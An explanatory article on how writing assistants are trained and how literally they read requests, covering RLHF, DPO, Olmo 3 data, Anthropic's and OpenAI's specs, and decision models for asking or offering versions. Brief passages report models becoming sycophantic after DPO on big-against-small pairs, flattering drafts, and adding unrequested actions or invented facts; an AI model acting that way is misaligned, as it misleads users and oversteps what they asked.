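# Literal instruction following versus creative interpretation in language-model writing assistants

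## How does a language model learn to follow a writing request?

A language-model writing assistant takes a request in ordinary words and returns a draft, an edit or a piece of creative writing. The request rarely specifies everything. "Write a short poem about the sea" fixes the form, subject and rough length, but leaves open who speaks, whether the lines rhyme, and whether the sea stands for something else. A model can interpret such a request literally, adding nothing beyond what was asked, or creatively, inferring a wider aim and choosing content, form or style that the request leaves open. How much freedom a model takes depends largely on how its developers trained it, and the longest stage of that training does not distinguish requests from other text.

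### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce writing, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, which produces a base model, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

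A base model may continue a writing request without carrying it out, because nothing in its training marks the request as something to carry out. The line "Write a short poem about the sea" could appear on a school worksheet, where the next line might be "Write a short story about a storm". It could also open a forum post complaining about homework, or appear above a poem. Each of these continuations is a reasonable prediction.

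In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with three more story prompts, including one about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. The researchers chose the request to illustrate this behavior, but they did not select among outputs. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random webpage.

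A base model can still write the poem if the surrounding text makes a poem likely, for instance when two or three requests with finished poems come first. This affects any comparison between models, because some of a base model's apparent inability is due to a poor prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the tuned model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included such examples.

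### Learning from examples

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the base stage, and a tuned model is one that has been through it. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now from requests paired with good answers, until an answer becomes the most likely text to follow a request.

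For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write answers. In their sample of customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for generated text and another 11.2% for brainstorming. The contractors had instructions to infer what the person behind each prompt intended, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The model therefore learned from their answers how far to read past the literal words of a request. The contractors' writing habits also shape what the model produces. If nearly every example poem rhymes, the model will probably write a rhymed poem even when the request doesn't mention rhyme.

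OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. On that account, the base model could already respond to a request for a poem by writing one, though it could also continue the request as a worksheet or a forum post.

### Learning from rankings

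People often find it easier to compare two poems than to write a good one, and preference tuning makes use of this. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

From the pairs, developers train a reward model, which takes a request x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For two answers a and b to the same request, the scores have to fit the choices people made through the formula

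P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either. If one leads by one point, raters should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages.

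The formula leaves out a good deal about the judgments behind it. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, and none of the contractors had sent the prompts themselves. The formula also hides divided opinion. If half of all readers love a strange poem and half dislike it, the reward model should give it the same score as a plain poem, just as it would if no reader had a preference between the two.

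The next step changes the model that writes. Call it π, and call the model it starts from, normally the instruction-tuned one, the reference model π_ref. Training aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the answers that π writes. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for texts like those it learned from, and without the penalty π can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

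This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The reason is that the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best π is π*. The ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score.

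The number β controls how fast that factor grows. Suppose the reference model writes poems A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A half a point higher, which corresponds to raters choosing A 62% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model writes A about 1.6 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 148 times as often. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, while a small β can make it almost always favor a poem that raters only mildly prefer. If A and B have the same score, their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Real training only approaches this solution. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is adjusted step by step toward those that score well.

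### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution backwards. If π* follows from a reward, then the reward follows from π*:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the preference formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so Z(x) cancels. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of π and π_ref alone.

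Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and train π directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The formula keeps the same β, so training still pulls π toward the reference model without a separate penalty term.

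In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if people's choices follow the preference formula. Training on a finite set of pairs for a finite time may not reach it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that performance rose with more DPO training and then fell, with the peak differing between tasks, so they tuned the amount of data like any other setting.

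### What developers do now

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models, which makes them useful for studying current practice. The chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, still broadly follows the 2022 outline, with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Not all models follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, another open model, as using reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 as going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

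Language models now do much of the training work that people once did. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts for instruction tuning, and other models, including GPT-4.1, wrote many of the answers. For one large group of preference pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. For a second group, GPT-4.1 served as a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human readers. It rated four answers to each prompt, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers became the pair.

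A model trained on such pairs learns any consistent difference between the two texts, including unintended ones. Bigger models write longer answers, and Ettinger and colleagues saw models learn length along with quality, so for chat they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that there were 125,000 big-against-small pairs, and that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that flatters the user) more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the big-against-small pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

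In the reinforcement-learning stage, a program scores answers to checkable demands, such as a word limit, and a model judge scores open-ended chat. The program returns 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, while the judge gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge prompt that Ettinger and colleagues printed lists creativity alongside helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and the user's explicit constraints, and a single score covers them all. An answer that misses a word limit therefore gets no reward from the program, whereas the penalty for a dull poem depends on the judge.

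The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model hint at how the training stages differ. IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, and AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare whole answers with another model's.

| Stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 87.7 | 42.2 |
| After DPO | 87.3 | 69.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 59.8 |

DPO greatly increased the judge's preference for the answers but did not improve constraint following. Reinforcement learning then raised the constraint score by a point and a half and lowered the AlpacaEval score by ten points. Training on constraints may not have caused that drop, because this final stage also included mathematics and code. But in a separate experiment on a smaller model, training on constraints alone lowered AlpacaEval scores as IFEval scores rose, and mixing in other tasks prevented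 the loss.

Base models have also changed. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base training. A current base model has therefore already been trained on requests followed by answers, and is probably more likely than GPT-3 was to respond to the sea request with a poem.

### Surprisal and temperature

Researchers usually measure how predictable writing is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token. For example, a toy model might have only four possible next words after "The sea was": "calm" with probability 1/2, "grey" with 1/4, "empty" with 1/8 and "literate" with 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so "calm" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "grey" 2, and "empty" and "literate" 3 each. A token that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero. The surprisal of a passage is the average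 over its tokens. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure surprisal in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Surprisal depends on which model supplies the probabilities and what text that model has already seen. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that a story consisting of the one word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about one in 500 for each token, mostly because the scoring model had no context to predict it from. Putting the writing prompt before the story fixed this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used a scoring model from a different family than the writing model, specifically a base model, whereas *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the same model to write continuations and to score the human ones. High surprisal doesn't guarantee quality, since shuffling the words of a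 good sentence also raises it.

Users and developers can also make a trained model more or less predictable by changing the sampling temperature, T. Before drawing a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the toy model's "calm" rises from 50% to 73% and "literate" falls from 12.5% to 4.5%. At T = 2, "calm" falls to 37% and "literate" rises to 18.5%. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at 1.0 during reinforcement learning and at 0.6 when testing the chat models, so the same model's output can look more or less varied depending on who runs it.

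### One text and many texts

Originality is how far a text differs from what is common or expected, while output diversity is how much the texts produced for the same request differ from one another. A model's outputs can have either quality without the other. If a model answered every request for a sea poem with the same monologue by an anchor that has forgotten its ship, each user would get something original, but a teacher who collected the poem from thirty pupils would see no diversity. Another model might produce thirty poems that are diverse but unoriginal, with one about gulls, one about a lighthouse and one about a drowned sailor, all of them typical of amateur anthologies.

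The training objective treats originality within an answer and variety across answers differently. A reward model or a judge scores one answer at a time, so it can in principle reward originality if the raters behind it liked original work, but it cannot detect that an answer matches the last fifty. Only the KL penalty in the preference-tuning objective preserves variety across answers. Ettinger and colleagues, following what they call common practice, left that penalty out of their reinforcement-learning stage. They report that this caused no over-optimisation or instability, but without the penalty, a model could maximise the objective by always giving the same top-scoring poem.

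## When does a writer want more, or less, than the request says?

Two people can type the same request and want different amounts of freedom from the model. A student who pastes in an essay and asks for help with its flow has usually decided what the essay argues, while someone who asks for a poem about the sea may have decided only on the subject. One useful way to sort writing requests is by how many choices the user has already made. In a transformation, the user provides a text and wants a new version of it, such as a translation, a proofread copy or a smoother draft. In a brief, the user provides facts and a purpose, and the model writes the text. In an open invitation, the user names a subject or a mood and leaves nearly everything else to the model.

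### Three requests, each read three ways

Suppose a user asks a model to improve the flow of this paragraph: "My grandmother kept bees. She kept them for forty years. She was never stung, or she never told us. The hives are empty now." A model that reads the request too literally might take flow to mean fewer full stops and return "My grandmother kept bees, and she kept them for forty years, and she was never stung, or she never told us, and the hives are empty now." A model that reads it too freely might add the smell of clover and close with a sentence about memory, inventing part of the family's recollection. A better version would be "My grandmother kept bees for forty years and was never stung, or never told us. The hives are empty now." This removes the repetition but keeps the facts and the doubt about the stings. It also keeps the last sentence short, as the user probably wanted.

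Suppose a user writes, "Write a notice for the lobby: elevator out of service Tuesday 9 to 1, repairs." An overly literal answer would be the same line with better punctuation, which the user could have posted without help. An overly free answer might add a joking apology from the elevator and promise that a porter will carry everyone's shopping. Residents of some buildings would enjoy the joke, but the promise would be false if the building has no porter. A good notice puts the day and hours first and leaves a marked gap for a phone number, which the model doesn't know and shouldn't invent. It also suggests that residents who can't manage the stairs plan around those hours, which goes beyond the request but follows from its purpose.

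"Write a short poem about the sea" is an example of an open invitation. Four rhymed lines about waves, gulls and salt would satisfy it literally and would pass a constraint-checking program like the one in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage. Three pages of prose about insomnia would be too free, since they ignore the requested length, form and subject. A fitting answer might be twelve lines in which a daughter reads the tide tables aloud to a father who has sold his boat, because these details serve the request even though the user didn't ask for them.

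One of the two mistakes is easier to notice than the other. A user whose paragraph comes back with an invented smell of clover can see the mistake by comparing it with the original, but a user who gets the poem about gulls has nothing to compare it with and may conclude that this is how the model writes.

Many requests mix these types. "Finish this story" leaves the existing pages fixed and the rest open, so a model could reasonably invent a new character but shouldn't rename an old one. "Make this better", attached to a draft, could mean anything from checking the spelling to changing the structure. The model has to work out which choices the user considers settled, and developers have written down some of what they expect it to do in such cases.

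### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models and plays a central part in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

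The request in the first example is singular, but the fitting answer gives more than one word. This is safe because the user can read the extra words in a second and still choose between them. Edits to an essay's argument are riskier because they replace choices the user has already made, and the user may have to search for the changes.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider the user's final goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions, and wellbeing, as well as the immediate request. Most of Anthropic's examples involve code, but they carry over to prose fairly well. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, a model proofreading a history essay that puts the Battle of Hastings in 1067 could correct the commas, leave the date alone and mention that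 the battle took place in 1066. Unstated standards include staying in the programming language the user is already using, just as an editor might keep British spelling in a British essay. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still attempt the fix the user's way. An editor who finds an ending weak could also say so and still edit it the way the user wants.

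Considering a user's wellbeing can show that they want less than their request suggests. Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. Similarly, a finished essay may suit an office worker with a deadline but poorly serve someone who has said they are trying to become a better writer, even if both made the same request.

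Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It doesn't specify how ambiguous a request must be. This fits its general preference for judgment over fixed rules, which often fail to anticipate situations, though Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. For a writing assistant, this could mean that two users with similar essays get different amounts of editing, with no rule that explains the difference.

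### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI (2025) relies more on explicit rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it. Users and developers cannot override root rules. They can override user-level defaults, but only explicitly. They can also override guidelines implicitly, through context, background knowledge or the user's history. OpenAI gives the example of a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

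Three sections of that edition bear directly on how freely a model should write, and each sits at a different level.

| Section | Level | What OpenAI asks for | What can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the letter and spirit of instructions | Root | Consider the wording together with the intent and context behind it | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| Avoid overstepping | User | When transforming a text, change only what the user asked to have changed | An explicit instruction |
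| Be creative | Guideline | Where appropriate, go beyond the obvious and take some risks | An explicit instruction or the context |

A model therefore needs clearer permission to take liberties with a user's text than to write plainly. Suppose a user whose messages are full of puns asks for a translation of a business letter. The messages suggest a taste for wordplay, but under the overstepping rule that isn't enough to justify putting a pun in the letter. The user would have to say something like "feel free to liven it up". Context alone, however, can override the creativity guideline. If the user mentions that a poem is for a funeral program, or keeps striking out metaphors, the model should tone down its inventions without being asked.

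This arrangement seems sensible if unwanted changes to someone's own text usually do more harm than a plain poem. But it gives a cautious edit to people who would welcome a bold one and don't know to ask for it. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting the model tell the user, in an interactive chat, that further changes are warranted. When a program will use the output directly, the model should make the requested change without comment.

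OpenAI illustrates this difference with a short function that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. A developer asks the model to add type annotations and output only the modified code. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model also fixes the bug. In a chat, the model should still leave the bug in place but explain it below the code. For prose, the model would likewise leave 1067 in the essay and add a note about the date, or omit the note if the text is going straight into a publishing system.

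OpenAI asks the model to follow explicit instructions and also to address implied intent "reasonably", so the model still has to interpret a request to judge whether an edit oversteps it. A request to "improve the flow" explicitly permits changes to the sentences, but it is less clear whether it permits moving a paragraph or cutting an example that interrupts the argument.

### The bakery tweet

Under the creativity guideline, the model should aim for "delightful surprise" in settings such as brainstorming, entertainment and artistic collaboration, without sacrificing truthfulness, clarity or usefulness. In one example, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas real estate. "The House Always Wins" is acceptable, but "vegas living" violates the guideline because it is a cliché.

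In the other example, a user needs a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI counts a tweet that only restates the offer as a violation. In the answer it prefers, the model writes three tweets: one lists pastries, one compares a mother's love with the sweetness of the baked goods, and one jokes that the reader is probably Mom's favorite already. The model adds a short label to each saying when the user might want it, and ends by asking whether the user would like to include anything about the brand. When the user then asks for a mention of free shipping on orders over $80, the model returns only the tweet about a mother's love, with the shipping offer added and the rest nearly unchanged.

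The example shows how a model's freedom should shrink as a conversation proceeds. The initial request leaves much open, while the follow-up is close to a request to transform an existing text. But the preferred answer has a weakness that OpenAI doesn't discuss. The pastry tweet names cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, and the user never said that the bakery sells any of them. A bakery owner would notice, but a program that posted the tweet automatically would advertise cronuts that the bakery may not sell. A tweet for a real shop contains both wording and facts, and it is usually much safer to give a model creative freedom over the wording than over the facts.

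### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a newer edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition is founded on faithfulness to human intent and drops most of the detailed guidance on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

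The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec probably keeps the difference in override rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the new edition with an earlier one and found that users can still explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the official changelog and the additions in an intermediate edition dated August 18. It lists no change to the sections on overstepping or creativity, although a news summary could easily omit a small one.

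In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes two ways for a model to fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users did not anticipate. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This presumably rules out quietly softening the email while drafting it. The model could write the angry version and mention the risk, or offer a calmer version alongside it.

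Other examples in the new edition concern what to leave out. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants to ask colleagues to change restaurants and has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy in a separate conversation. The model should mention only dietary restrictions. In another case, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the model writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf without mentioning that. Neither request contains an instruction to keep a secret, so the model has to infer from the message's purpose and readers that the user wants something left out.

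Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That criticism seems fair for the pregnancy example, since few people would want an assistant to announce their pregnancy to colleagues. The example offers little help with a wordy but carefully built essay, where two good editors might disagree about how much to cut.

Developers can also specify how much a model may change a writer's text in their own applications. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model to "preserve the author's content and wording" when it edits. Such an instruction makes a default explicit, so the model doesn't have to infer what the writer wants.

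### What behavior and stated wishes can reveal

Without such an instruction, a model needs evidence of what the user wants. According to Infobae, OpenAI says it retired its style rules because preferences vary by language, culture and individual, and because users' feedback and context are the evidence of those preferences. Some kinds of evidence are better than others.

Follow-up messages can show where a model did more or less than the user wanted, but some are ambiguous. A user who writes "put my last sentence back" identifies exactly where the model overstepped. A user who writes "make it more vivid" may have wanted vivid writing from the start, or may have decided that only after seeing the plain version, and someone reading the logs can't tell which from the message. Logs also contain only the answer the user received, so they can't show whether a user who accepted a safe poem would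 have preferred a strange one.

A user's silence is even weaker evidence. Suppose a model rewrites paragraphs for 100 users, and 60 of them like the result. Half of the satisfied users leave without another message, and so do 40% of the dissatisfied ones, who give up and fix the text themselves. The silent group then has 30 satisfied users and 16 dissatisfied ones, so about 65% of it is satisfied, barely more than the 60% of all users. Silence would be much stronger evidence if dissatisfied users nearly always complained, but a developer can't tell from the silent sessions alone whether they do.

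Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems and adds others. Writers can give reasons that logs don't contain, for instance that a clumsy sentence is a quotation from a relative. But people often describe their wishes in general terms, without a particular text in mind. Someone who says that an assistant should never touch their wording may still welcome a better verb. A stated wish can also be out of date or too broad. Clubic describes how OpenAI handles a user who once asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later wants a molten chocolate cake, the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, the model shouldn't ask anything, because the earlier wish plainly didn't cover that. An instruction to keep every email under 100 words raises the same issue when the user needs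 to write a letter of condolence.

Models can also learn the wrong lesson from users' behavior and give people what pleases them. In an example from OpenAI's new edition, a user who has described themselves as a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan account. Newsroom America reports the general principle that a model shouldn't infer a preferred perspective merely from a guess about what the user wants to hear. An editor that praises every draft could get many friendly replies from people who wanted criticism.

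The contractors who ranked responses for preference tuning in Ouyang and colleagues' study had not sent the prompts themselves, so their rankings reflect a reader's idea of what the sender intended. Such rankings may work well for a translation, where most readers would agree on what the sender wanted, but for a poem they mix the contractor's guess about the sender with the contractor's own taste.

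### When is a departure worth the risk?

A simple calculation can make the choice more concrete. The numbers here are invented for illustration, not measured. Let the literal reading be worth 0. If the model departs from it and the user wanted that, the user gains G. If the user did not want it, the user loses L. Let p be the chance that the user wants the departure. The expected value of departing is then

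pG − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when

p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a user asks a model to edit a paragraph. A bold rewrite might be somewhat better than a light edit, so let G = 0.4. An unwanted rewrite destroys work that the user then has to repair, so let L = 0.8. The threshold is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, so the model should rewrite boldly only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the user wants it to.

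For an open poem, a surprising piece might be much better than a conventional one, and a user who dislikes it loses only a few seconds and has to ask again. With G = 0.6 and L = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1/0.7, or one in seven. The model should then try something surprising even if most users would have preferred the ordinary poem. A model can therefore reasonably be cautious with a paragraph and adventurous with a poem without changing its general attitude to creativity.

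This result matches OpenAI's different override rules. Requiring explicit permission to alter a user's text crudely sets a high threshold for p, while encouraging creativity by default sets a low one. But a fixed rule doesn't adjust when L changes. If the editing software highlights every change and the user can reject each with a click, L might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which would lower the threshold from two thirds to one third. If the text goes to a printer before anyone reads it, L could be far above 0.8.

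The calculation treats departing from the request as a yes-or-no choice, although a model can depart a little. It also assumes that someone can estimate p, when the evidence for p is often as weak as the silent sessions above. Finally, it counts only the current user's gains and losses, so it ignores any effect on readers who receive many similar texts.

### Asking first

A model can also ask the user what they want. Suppose a question takes time and patience worth c to the user, and the answer reveals exactly what the user wants. The model then departs from the literal reading only when the user wants it to, so the expected value of asking is pG − c. Asking is better than the literal reading when p is above c/G, and better than departing without asking when p is below 1 − c/L.

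For the edited paragraph with c = 0.1, asking is best whenever p is between 25% and 87.5%. The expected values at four points are as follows.

| Chance that the user wants a bold rewrite | Light edit | Bold rewrite | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

With the same c of 0.1, asking a question is never the best choice for the open poem. The loss from an unwanted surprise is also 0.1, so the model may as well write the surprising poem and see what happens. In general, asking can be best for some value of p only if c is less than GL/(G + L), which is about 0.27 for the paragraph and 0.09 for the poem.

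Asking is also less useful when users can't answer reliably. They may know whether an editor can cut a paragraph, but "How unconventional should the poem be?" is hard to answer before seeing one. In the earlier example of editing a paragraph, with p at 50%, suppose the user's answer matches what they turn out to want only 80% of the time. The expected value of asking drops from 0.10 to −0.02, so the model would do better to make the light edit without asking. A question about something the user already knows, such as who will read the text or whether the argument is final, is more likely to be worth asking than a question about taste.

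Developers' advice is broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's 2025 edition tells the model to avoid trivial clarifying questions and, where it can, to give a robust answer or a safe guess and state its assumptions. It also discourages questions when a program will consume the output, since there may be nobody to answer. For long tasks, the GPT-6.2 guide that Search Engine Journal describes suggests that the model keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions and stop only when it is blocked, the scope changes substantially or the user has to make a decision. The guide also mentions a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. This lowers c, because the user no longer has to wait for the rest of the draft.

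### Offering several versions

The remaining option is to write more than one version and let the user choose. If the model offers both a light edit and a bold rewrite, the user gains G when the rewrite is welcome and can ignore it otherwise. The calculation is the same as for asking a question, except that k, the effort of reading the extra version, replaces c. With k = 0.05, offering both versions of the paragraph beats offering either one alone when p is between 12.5% and about 94%. For the poem, offering both a conventional and a surprising version is best when p is between about 8% and 50%. Above that, it is better to offer only the surprising one.

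Alternatives, unlike questions, let the user react to actual text. Someone who couldn't have described the poem they wanted may recognize it immediately. But alternatives take longer to read as the piece gets longer, while a question about a long report takes no longer to answer than one about a tweet. Several versions therefore suit tweets, titles, opening lines and single words. OpenAI's three bakery tweets and Anthropic's several words for "happy" both take a few seconds to read. For a 3,000-word report, it makes more sense to ask a question first or to show two alternative outlines.

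Several versions also help when the user wants a departure but the model doesn't know which. Suppose each surprising poem has a 30% chance of pleasing the user, independently of the others. Three poems then give about a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. With G = 0.6 and 0.05 subtracted for the effort of reading each poem, a fourth poem is just worth including because it adds about 0.06 in expected value, but a fifth is not because it adds only about 0.04. The benefit depends on the poems differing in ways the user cares about. If a model offers three poems in which a daughter reads tide tables to her father, and changes only the weather, a user who dislikes one will probably dislike them all, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays close to 30%.

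## How literally do current models take a request, and what does that do to the writing?

Every model has a default way of reading requests, which developers change from one release to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI describe many of these changes in guides for programmers who build on their models. The guides contain few measurements and are mostly about code, but they record how each company thinks its models have changed in the way they handle instructions.

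### Claude models, 2025 to 2026

In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier Claude models. Customers who liked the older models' "above and beyond" behavior might now have to ask for it, for instance by requesting an analytics dashboard with as many relevant features as possible instead of just a dashboard.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, went further in the same direction. According to Anthropic, earlier models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 takes them literally, so older prompts can give unexpected results. *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's guide for ordinary users, recommends rereading saved instructions such as "be brief", which the model may now follow more precisely. Someone who added those words to stop an older model from rambling could now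 get a three-sentence cover letter.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* has the strongest wording in the series. It says the model does not infer requests the user didn't make or silently extend an instruction from one item to another. This is most noticeable at low effort, a setting that makes the model do less work on each answer. If a user pastes in a newsletter with three items and asks for a shorter headline on the first, the model should leave the other two alone, and a user who wants all three shortened has to say so. Anthropic also noticed that when a code review prompt asks only for serious problems, the model may investigate just as thoroughly but report less of what it finds. A writer who gives an editing assistant the same instruction might get two comments on a chapter and not know whether the chapter had few problems or the model had left out the smaller ones.

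Later models were more likely to go beyond the request. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a model released in June 2026, reports that the model follows instructions better, to the point that one short instruction can steer most behavior. Without such an instruction, the model can elaborate more than the task needs, and it occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model can add steps, apply its own judgment about what the task should be, and write longer reports than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that on open-ended programming tasks, the model delivers what the user asked for and sometimes more. Adding an instruction to leave out extras reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in how often the model completed the task.

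Taking a request literally means doing what it says and adding nothing, and these releases suggest that the two can change separately. Fable 5 follows stated instructions better than Opus 4.8 did but is also more likely to add something, so it doesn't fit well on a single scale from literal to creative. Anthropic's advice to users has changed less than the models have. Its *Prompting best practices*, which also covers the Fable models, still tells users to ask explicitly if they want more than the task strictly requires.

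### GPT models over the same period

OpenAI's guides also show movement in more than one direction. *Using GPT-4.1* says OpenAI trained that 2025 model to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which tended to infer intent more liberally. *Using GPT-5.5* describes a model that interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". *Using GPT-5.6* reports that the next release is better at inferring the user's underlying goal and how much work they intend, so users often don't need to prescribe every step.

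GPT-6 Astra follows instructions even better, but when a request is unclear, it is more likely than earlier models to ask a question instead of making an assumption. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes sample prompts for developers who find this excessive, one of which tells the model to infer the user's intent and complete the task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the current model, may still propose a next step and wait for confirmation, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. In writing assistants, these questions are probably more useful for essay edits than for short poems.

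Both companies also describe style habits that have little to do with how literally a model interprets a request and can appear even when it follows the request exactly. GPT-6 Astra favors lists and tables and may repeat certain phrases across sessions, so OpenAI supplies a list of phrases to prohibit. Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases, but its sentences can be long and dense. Anthropic offers an instruction against "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do.

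### From code to prose

Some of this guidance probably applies to prose too, since the same models handle both kinds of work and a few of the instructions are about writing. For editing, OpenAI suggests telling GPT-5.5 to preserve the requested length, structure and genre first, and then to improve clarity without adding claims or a more promotional tone. For promotional drafts, it suggests separating facts from creative wording and using placeholders where a fact is missing. Following that advice would probably have kept the invented cronuts out of the bakery's tweet.

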